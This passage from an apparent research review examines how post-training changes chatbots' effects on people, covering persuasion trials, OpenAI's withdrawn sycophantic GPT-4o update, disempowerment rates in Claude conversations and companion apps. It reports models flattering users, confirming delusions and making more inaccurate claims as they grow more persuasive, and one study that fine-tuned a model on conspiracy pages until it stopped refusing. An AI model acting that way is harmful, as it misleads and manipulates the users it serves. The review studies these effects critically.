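Hackenburg and colleagues count selecting responses by their scores as post-training, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the responses. Shapira and colleagues selected responses in the same way. A developer could go further and use the scores for reinforcement learning, which Hackenburg and colleagues didn't try.

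The researchers tested each Llama in four versions: with SFT, with the reward model, with both and with neither. The version with neither had still been through SFT on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so it was already an assistant. The table compares the gains with those from other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | 95% interval or p |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies, Llama models | +2.32 | p < 0.001 |
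| SFT on persuasive conversations, Llama models | +0.26 | p = 0.230 |
| Reward model chooses replies, commercial models | +0.63 | p = 0.003 |
| OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, August 2024 to March 2025 | +3.50 | p < 0.001 |
| Ten times as much pre-training compute | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

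Without either method, the Llama models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so the reward model increased their effect by 32%. SFT had little or no effect, since its p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.7 points. It may have failed because some large changes in opinion happened only because the person was easy to persuade, and imitating the model's side of those conversations teaches nothing useful. The two methods didn't interact significantly, so using both gained roughly the sum of their effects, about 2.6 points.

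The reward model helped the small Llama more than average. In a preprint of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that it raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably the source of the abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their replies to the same message are more alike, which would give the reward model less to choose between.

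### Does training matter more than size?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that future gains in persuasion are more likely to come from post-training and prompting than from larger models. Their strongest evidence is the gain of 3.50 points between the two versions of GPT-4o, which is larger than the 3.19 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. The 3.50 figure includes conversations in which their own reward model chose the replies, but the two versions also differed by about 3.1 points without it (11.76 compared with 8.62).

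It is reasonable to assume that the versions differed only in post-training, but this isn't confirmed. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either version, and the researchers used a single outside estimate of GPT-4o's compute for both.

Size mattered a great deal over the full range of models. Among models the researchers trained on the same ordinary conversations, the smallest Qwen moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the largest Llama, which used about 5,000 times as much compute, moved them by 8.7. The conclusion applies to models that are already large, where another tenfold increase is very expensive and a new training recipe costs comparatively little.

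Personalisation added less than half a point, whether the researchers put the user's views in the prompt or included personal details in the training data. Several strategies from research on human persuasion also did badly. Models told to appeal to the user's moral values, or to draw out the user's views before arguing, were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

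### More claims, and more false ones

The prompt to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked the accuracy of the claims made in the conversations. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims, and a version of it with web search scored each one from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for accuracy.

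Most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered the share of their claims that were accurate. The reward model reduced this share by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. The share was 12.5 points lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version. When the newer version was prompted to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. It also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, so a participant would have seen roughly nine or ten inaccurate claims in one conversation instead of about two.

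More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the models with the same ordinary training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. SFT on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same, perhaps because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the small Llama. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain when it is estimated across separate experiments. GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims was 12 to 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, depending on the prompt. The two versions of GPT-4o were tested in the same experiment, so this problem doesn't affect their comparison.

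<br>

The false claims might have persuaded people, or they might have been a by-product of making more claims. To test this, the researchers told the large Llama to use made-up information. It became no more persuasive (−0.73 points, p = 0.157), but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Stronger evidence is that conditions with more inaccurate claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. Warmth training also made models less accurate without anyone asking for errors.

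The number of claims seems to matter. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the versions and prompts in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues call it a key variable. But it explains much less of the reward model's effect. That method added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. The rest must have come from other features of the chosen replies, such as which claims they made or how well they answered the user's objections. The number of claims also wasn't randomised separately from the prompts, and a prompt to use evidence may change the quality of an argument as well as the number of facts in it.

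To estimate what someone could achieve by combining all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had disagreed at the start, they moved opinions by 26.1 points. The 500 conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

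### What was left after a month

A month later, the researchers questioned people from the first experiment again. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. For one set of conversations, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2.

Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved them by 6.1 points at first, nearly 3 points less than a conversation did. After a month, the message's effect was 3.0 points, and the conversation had lost almost all of its advantage. An approach that persuades people more at first may therefore have little advantage later.

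The versions trained for persuasion came in later experiments, and nobody followed up the people who talked to them. If the reward model's 2.3-point gain faded as fast as GPT-4o's overall effect, slightly less than 1 point would be left after a month, and none would be left if it faded like the advantage of conversation.

### One model trained in stages

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried to measure what each training stage adds to a model's persuasiveness. They began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they trained it on conspiracy web pages until it complied. They then trained it with SFT on a collection of arguments from Anthropic, followed by identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO.

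For IPO, they paired arguments for the same claim when one had changed readers' ratings much more than the other. Call the more persuasive argument A and the other B. The training program adjusts the model to minimise

[log(P(A)/P₀(A)) − log(P(B)/P₀(B)) − 1/(2τ)]²

where P is the probability under the model in training and P₀ the probability at the start of this stage. DPO keeps rewarding the model for favouring A more strongly. IPO aims for a fixed gap, 1/(2τ), and penalises the model for overshooting it.

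The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Everyone read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation, and rated their agreement before and after reading each one. The models tailored their texts to the reader's background and values. The control group read a single sentence stating the position.

| Source of the text | People | Mean change in attitude |
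|---|---|---|
| Single neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, plus persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, plus IPO | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Persuasive SFT increased the change in attitude by d = 0.30 over conspiracy training alone (p = 0.006). IPO added 0.03 (p = 0.807). With about 175 people in each group, the standard error of IPO's effect is √(2/175), or 0.107, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.24. IPO could therefore have raised or lowered the change in attitude by more than half of SFT's effect. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 would have taken about nine times as many people. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show that the two versions are equally persuasive, although they write in their abstract that IPO "provided no additional benefit".

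IPO may also have barely changed the model. Its preference pairs came from the same arguments as the SFT data, and each training step was at most a tenth as large as in the persuasive SFT. The researchers chose the settings by having another model judge whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive.

The evidence for the effect of SFT also has a weakness, because the comparison model had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. SFT on any set of clear, well-organised arguments might have made that model more persuasive. A group that read texts from the original Llama, or from a version trained on good but unpersuasive writing, would have helped to test this.

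There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4's tailored arguments worked no better than a single sentence (d = −0.01), whereas written messages from newer OpenAI models moved people by 6 to 7 points in the British experiments. In a supplementary analysis, the IPO version trailed the SFT version by 0.03 to 0.24 points at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the IPO version's overall mean is slightly higher. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight. They say they settled their plan before collecting data, but readers can't check this.

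Neither study supports a general ranking of SFT and preference training. SFT failed in one and worked in the other, while learning from comparisons worked only where SFT failed, but the studies tested quite different things. Hackenburg and colleagues applied SFT to assistants that could already argue well, and their reward model learned from the outcomes of more than 56,000 conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues applied SFT to a damaged model and then reused the same arguments for IPO. Their experiment also used fixed texts, so it couldn't detect an improvement in responding to objections.

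### From trained persuaders to ordinary assistants

These two experiments traced the effects of training on people further than the ones on sycophancy and warmth did. Both randomly assigned people to versions of a model with different weights, then measured a change in the people. *PRISM-X* also trained its models, but it measured which ones people liked. The British study also tested each method on more than one model, so its results are less likely to depend on a single lucky training run.

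However, the researchers trained these models to persuade, used changes of opinion to select the training data and told the models to argue for a position. Companies instead reward ordinary assistants for being helpful, correct and pleasant. Participants were also paid to discuss a political issue they hadn't chosen, and it's unclear how often people would keep up such a conversation by choice.

The update to GPT-4o is the closest evidence on ordinary training, because OpenAI made it for a general product. It suggests that routine training can change a model's persuasive power by several points. But both versions were told to persuade in the experiment, so the result measures how well the model argues when instructed to. A model can get better at this without becoming more likely to push its users towards an opinion.

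Ordinary preference training might still increase persuasion as a side effect. In *PRISM-X*, it made responses longer and more specific, and such responses may contain more of the claims associated with changes of opinion. To test this, researchers could take an open model's checkpoints from before and after preference training and randomly assign people to discuss a contested subject with one of them. In half the conversations, a prompt would tell the model to persuade. The other half would show whether preference training changes the model's effect on people's beliefs when nobody has asked it to persuade them.

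## What has been observed in products that people use?

Companies that run chatbots can randomly give different versions of a model to different users, but they publish little of what they learn. Outsiders rely on company statements, forum posts and their own tests of the products. This evidence comes from ordinary use, which trials can only imitate, but it seldom shows which training choice caused a change. The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

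### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. It combined several changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data, one of which added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

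OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but the company did not yet use their work in launch decisions.

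OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model anyway because its numbers were favourable, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the difference subtle.

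OpenAI's explanation shifted slightly within a week. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer, later account, it blamed the combination of changes and called this an early assessment. Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so OpenAI's view of that signal's role remains an informed opinion. OpenAI could test whether one change was enough to cause the problem by training a model on each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes it named.

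### Why the A/B test gave no warning

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users a new version of its product, leaves the others with the old one and compares the two groups. Because the assignment is random, the test estimates the policy effect on whatever the company measures. Its advantage over most academic trials is that people use the product for their own purposes. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use.

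The April test may therefore have correctly shown that people liked the new model. But the company had also used people's thumbs-up clicks to train it, and a model that has learned to get those clicks should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

It is harder to explain why people liked the model in the test but complained about it after release. OpenAI hasn't published the test's size, length or results. The average rating could have been good even if a minority strongly disliked the model, or the flattery may have become tiresome only with longer use. After release, people could also compare their conversations and learn to recognise the flattery. A small test can't reproduce that, because most of a participant's friends still have the old version.

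OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good, and to test for sycophancy in its reviews. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can help find faults, but their ratings won't show how an average user would react, because people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably unusually interested in it.

### The switch to GPT-5

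OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes an immediate backlash from people who had become attached to GPT-4o. They complained that the new model had forgotten their rapport and could not follow the private language they had developed with the old one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users. In October he promised a new version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o.

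Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members where people discuss romantic relationships with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. They collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments, scored the emotional tone of each day's texts and sorted them by topic. They then used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a break in a trend at a known date. In its usual form, it fits

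Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × D(t) × (t − t₀)

where Y(t) is the outcome on day t, t₀ is the day of the release, and D(t) is 0 before that day and 1 from then on. The number c is the sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in the slope afterwards.

This design assumes that the old trend would have continued if OpenAI had not released GPT-5. Nobody can check this, because the forum had no comparison group whose members were certain to keep the old model. News coverage of the backlash could have changed the tone by itself. Upset members may also have posted more and contented ones less, which would lower the average mood of the posts even if most members felt no different. GPT-4o's return also makes the effect of the release harder to isolate, because members then chose whether to pay for it.

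The sampling could also distort the trend. Reddit limits each request to 1,000 posts, so the researchers requested the highest-scoring and newest posts, and added others by following individual users. They did this between October and December 2025, so the newest posts probably all came from after the release, which would leave popular posts overrepresented in the earlier months.

Even a perfect estimate of the jump would mix two effects. GPT-5 may have been less pleasant to talk to, and people had also lost a companion they knew. A trial that randomly gave new users either model would measure the first effect alone. OpenAI could have measured the second by letting randomly chosen existing users keep GPT-4o for another month.

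Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Participants found the companies' changes, such as new guardrails and the withdrawal of models, more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some wrote instructions to restore their companion's old behaviour, or moved it to another company's chatbot. Their accounts show that a product change can hurt people who are attached to a model, but not how many. The researchers recruited mainly in companion communities, and kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and unreliable answers.

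People also change how they write when they switch models. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 sessions from 2023 and 2024 with a public chatbot. Most users quickly settled into a few ways of phrasing requests, but began to experiment again when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Some of the difference between conversations before and after a switch may therefore come from the users. Zhu and colleagues accept that such data can't support causal claims, and people in their sample chose when to switch.

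### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which gave them data that outsiders can't access. The researchers define people as disempowered to the extent that they hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's values, they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

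| Type of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model's answers could give the user false beliefs | The model confirms a delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the model | The user trusts only the model's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to the model | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

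A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

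The risk was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, it was usually by validating what the person already believed, and rarely by inventing facts. For example, some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED".

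The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018%, they seemed to have acted against their own values. For example, some sent a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a conversation to report that the advice they got went wrong.

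All of these rates depend on the classifier's accuracy. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "moderate" as a match for "severe". Small errors can greatly distort the rate for such a rare category. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the figure for reality distortion. The first filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would lower the rates. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

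### What users' ratings rewarded

To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations from the previous year in which people had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average. The share was also above average where users had adopted a distorted belief, but well below average where users' actions or value judgements had gone against their own values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret.

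A company can therefore use clicks to detect harm that users recognise in time, but users may click approvingly on harmful conversations if they never notice the harm. Training on these clicks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, can amplify even a mild preference for such conversations.

The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a conversation with a more cautious assistant. Someone who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner may simply be glad to get it. The subject of the conversation probably doesn't explain the ratings, though, because the pattern was the same in every subject area.

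Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 conversations that invited a disempowering response and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 draft 32 responses to each. Choosing the responses that the reward model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, so the reward model did little to encourage or prevent them. The researchers had picked the conversations most likely to provoke such responses, so the result may not hold for ordinary ones.

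In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer technical failures to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

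### Testing ChatGPT as users see it

Outsiders can test a product by writing to it. Most use an API, which lets software send messages directly to the model, because copying text into a website by hand is slow. Kirgis and colleagues used both the API and the website to see whether the results agree. They used 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies and signs of mania. Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user for 20 turns, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT.

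Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
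| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

On the website, GPT-5 scored about 5 points lower than GPT-4o on harmful behaviours. The standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 2.4 to 7.9, so the improvement is clear despite the small number of conversations. The difference in protective behaviours could easily be due to chance. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the improvement to OpenAI's policy choices, which is plausible after months of criticism. But GPT-5 was a new model, so the comparison can't show whether post-training caused the improvement.

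The gap between the API and the website was large for GPT-4o, but for GPT-5 it could be due to chance. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there is no sign that it does so through the API. If models were switched this way during the test, some of the website replies attributed to GPT-4o came from another model. This could explain why the replies attributed to GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API.

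The findings on sycophancy are less certain than those on delusions. The two graders' sycophancy scores correlated at only 0.21. Kirgis and colleagues also write that GPT-5 was sycophantic almost once per reply, but their figure of 0.78 is the total strength of the instances per reply, not a count of instances. If a typical instance had a strength of 2, there were only about four instances in every ten replies.

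In October 2025, they found more protective than harmful behaviour in GPT-5. In August, the developer of the benchmark that supplied the opening messages had tested GPT-5 through the same API and found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour. GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API name used for GPT-5 points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses. Two researchers could therefore test "GPT-5" two months apart and get opposite results because they had tested different models.

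### Companion apps and vulnerable users

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations donated by users of two companion apps, 98 from Character.AI and 47 from Replika, with 386 from a four-week study of GPT-4.1. A language model sorted each user message into one of five states, such as inner distress, and each reply into one of seven types. The researchers estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to a user in a given state. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain a system's observed choices. These rewards summarise what the chatbot does and needn't match the ones its developers used in training.

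When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was an estimated 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI, and 30 points more likely than Replika, to give practical support such as advice. Replika tended to ask questions instead. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

These differences don't show how the three systems would treat the same person. The GPT-4.1 users were participants in a study, while the others chose an app and then chose which chats to donate. Character.AI's users also talk to characters that other users created, so its average covers many different sets of instructions. The classifier missed about two thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, so all three systems look more compliant than they were.

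*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used donated chats from the same two apps, and the two teams share a co-author, so their samples may overlap. The researchers found at least one sign of emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63.2% of 114 conversations, and signs of actual harm to the user or their relationships in 10.5% (12 conversations).

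These rates are far higher than those for Claude, but they measure different things. People go to companion apps for emotional support, while about 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development. Nguyen and colleagues also counted a conversation if a single message showed a sign of overreliance, so long conversations had more chances to be counted. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed such signs.

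### A change at Mistral

A company can also replace the system behind a chatbot while the chatbot looks almost the same. Vasilyev (2026) happened to record such a change in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*. He had chatbots from Mistral, Google and Anthropic score 40 actions by American presidents and 15 imaginary reforms twice a day for 30 days, starting on 13 September 2026. On 27 September, Mistral renamed its "incognito" mode "Temporary chat", and a separate "Think" option disappeared the next day. All eight quantities he compared for Mistral shifted on the day the name changed.

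| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of comments on actions (characters) | 30.8 | 89.5 |
| Length of comments on reforms (characters) | 22.6 | 86.5 |
| Size of scores for actions, ignoring the sign (0–5) | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in scores for actions (1–5) | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Scores for reforms (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.16 |
| Confidence in scores for reforms (1–5) | 3.74 | 2.72 |
| Difference between two runs on the same day | 0.66 | 0.46 |
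| Distance from the other chatbots' average score | 0.85 | 0.51 |

For five of the eight, the daily values after the change were either all higher or all lower than any before it. This is stronger evidence than the forum data, because the chatbot received the same prompts throughout and the results didn't depend on when people chose to post. Mistral mentioned in its release notes that it was moving accounts to a new system in phases, but didn't state which model the new system used. The change may have come from a different model, a new system prompt or both, so it can't be attributed to post-training. Vasilyev's questions also can't show whether the chatbot's warmth or flattery changed, though both may well have, given that it became less confident and three times as wordy.

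Vasilyev found two smaller shifts in Claude, neither of which he could explain. On six days, Sonnet 5 gave a later date for the end of its training data, and its comments were about 16% longer. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 gave more neutral scores. At one setting, 8% of its scores were zero, compared with 1% or less on other days. He picked out those five days after seeing the data, so chance is a more plausible explanation for this shift than for the one in Mistral.

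### What company records could show

Outsiders can't see which examples and reward signals went into an update, which users received it first, or how it did in A/B tests. They often can't tell whether an update happened at all. Companies have most of this information already, and could use it to estimate causal effects if they recorded and released:

- which version each user had on each day, and how the company decided who got it
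- what differed between the versions, including the reward signals and the system prompt
- the results for every outcome in every A/B test, including tests of versions that the company never released
- how many people in each group stopped using the product
- later outcomes, such as whether people regretted the advice they had followed

Phased releases are a missed opportunity to run experiments. Mistral moved its accounts gradually, so some users had the new system while others were still waiting. Only the company knows how it chose the order. If it had chosen at random, comparing the two groups would have been an experiment at almost no extra cost, but if paying customers went first, the comparison would be biased.

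A company could also keep a random group of users on the old version for several months. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. With 500,000 in each group, the company could detect a standardised effect of about 0.006. Questionnaires would be less precise, since most people ignore them. If only 1% replied, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.06, and people attached to one version might be more likely to answer.

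Large samples matter most for detecting rare harms. Suppose an update doubled the rate of severe reality distortion potential from 0.076% to 0.152%. A company would need about 31,000 conversations with each version, each from a different user, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a 10% relative increase would take about 2.2 million per version. An academic trial could hardly recruit that many people, but Anthropic classified 1.5 million conversations from a single week.

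Even with access to A/B results, it would be unclear which change caused an effect, because companies usually test a whole update at once. Isolating the effect of one reward signal would take another test comparing versions trained with and without it.

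## How large are the effects on a common scale?

The experiments in the preceding sections report results in rating points, dollars and odds ratios, which are hard to compare. The standardised effect, d, puts most of these results on one scale. The largest effects are on how people judge a quarrel just after hearing a verdict on it. The effects on attachment and habits are mostly around 0.2 standard deviations, and the effects of a month's use on average health are close to zero.

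### Putting the results in one table

When a study gives no standard deviation, we can often work one out from a confidence interval. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people felt 1.03 points more in the right after approval than after condemnation, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.26. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error was about 0.115. With about 400 people in each group, the standard error equals the standard deviation times √(2/400). This gives a standard deviation of about 1.62 points and a d of 1.03/1.62, or about 0.63.

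This method is rougher for the steering-vector trial. Its daily and weekly ratings are averaged over a month, and these averages vary less between people than single ratings do, so d is larger than it would be in a one-session study. For the intention to seek AI companionship, the researchers adjusted for earlier answers, which also narrows the interval and inflates d. The result for sadness has only a p-value, which gives a minimum for d. The d for political persuasion is based on an assumed standard deviation of 25 points, roughly that of the ratings in *PRISM-X*.

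The last column shows whether each effect is on the model's responses, the user's experience of the chat, or the user afterwards.

| Outcome | Raw effect | d | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rehani and colleagues: flattering instead of challenging chatbot, by prompt; reading one conversation* | | | |
| Sycophancy as readers rated it (1–5) | +1.39 | 2.32 | Responses |
| *Kirk and colleagues, PRISM-X: extra preference training; one session* | | | |
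| Graded sycophancy (1–10), tuned against untuned models | +0.50 | Not reported | Responses |
| Rating (0–100), tailored against generic model | +5.8 | 0.23 | Experience |
| Rating (0–100), pooled against generic model | +4.3 | 0.17 | Experience |
| *Cheng and colleagues: approval instead of condemnation, in a prepared text; one response* | | | |
| Feeling in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | 1.3 | Person |
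| *Cheng and colleagues: approval instead of condemnation, by prompt; eight turns* | | | |
| Feeling in the right (1–7) | +1.03 | 0.63 | Person |
| Willingness to repair (1–7) | −0.49 | −0.26 | Person |
| Intention to use it again (1–7) | +0.61 | 0.31 | Person |
| *Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic instead of neutral model, by prompt; three weeks* | | | |
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice (seven-point scale) | +0.37 | 0.19 | Person |
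| Satisfaction with social interactions (1–7) | −0.19 | −0.20 | Person |
| *Kirk and colleagues: warm instead of cold model, by steering vector; four weeks* | | | |
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.40 | 0.35 | Experience |
| Sadness when the week's conversations end (0–100) | +6.04 | At least 0.16 | Person |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.83 | About 0.2 | Person |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.48 | 0.51 | Person |
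| Emotional health | – | 0.00 | Person |
| Social health | – | 0.04 | Person |
| *Fang and colleagues: engaging voice instead of text; 28 days* | | | |
| Emotional dependence | −0.11 | Not reported | Person |
| *Hackenburg and colleagues: different post-training; one conversation* | | | |
| Opinion (0–100), reward model choosing Llama's replies | +2.32 | About 0.09 | Person |
| Opinion (0–100), newer against older GPT-4o | +3.50 | About 0.14 | Person |
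| *Dalmiere and colleagues: training to persuade; ten short texts* | | | |
| Change of attitude, SFT added | +0.075 | 0.30 | Person |
| Change of attitude, IPO added | +0.007 | 0.03 | Person |

With d = 0.2, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above 58% of the other group, and with d = 0.63, above 74%. Effects with the same d can differ in importance, since a small drop in satisfaction with one's friends is more serious than a small drop in how engaging a chatbot seems.

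Differences that are obvious in a model's text tend to have much smaller effects on people. Readers could easily tell a flattering chatbot from a challenging one, but three weeks with a flattering model changed users' habits and satisfaction by only about 0.2. These results come from different studies that made different comparisons, so they show a pattern but don't measure how much the effect shrinks.

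None of the experiments in the table measured what a real training step does to attachment, relationships or health.

### From odds ratios to additional people

Some outcomes are categories, such as the "dependency" pattern in the steering-vector trial, in which liking for the AI fell while sadness at the end of each week rose. Kirk and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.28 for this pattern, meaning that its odds were 1.28 times as high with the warm versions as with the cold ones. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

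Suppose 21% of people with a cold version show the pattern, a baseline that fits the paper's other figures. Their odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.266. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.28 gives odds of 0.340, which convert back to 0.340/1.340, or 25.4%. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, so there is one additional case for about every 23 people given a warm version, a figure epidemiologists call the number needed to harm. The relative increase in cases is about 21%, not the 28% that an odds ratio of 1.28 might suggest.

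The same odds ratio gives very different numbers at other baselines:

| Share with a cold version | Share with a warm version | One additional case in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 362 people |
| 5% | 6.3% | 76 people |
| 10% | 12.5% | 41 people |
| 21% | 25.4% | 23 people |
| 50% | 56.1% | 16 people |

The figure of one in 23 therefore doesn't apply to a rarer condition, such as a clinical addiction. If warmth raised the odds of a condition with a 1% baseline by the same factor, which nobody has shown, it would cause one additional case in about 360 people.

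The estimate is also imprecise. A one-sided p-value of 0.025 means the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from no effect, which implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 1.00 to 1.64. With a baseline of 21%, that interval runs from no additional cases to one additional case in 11.

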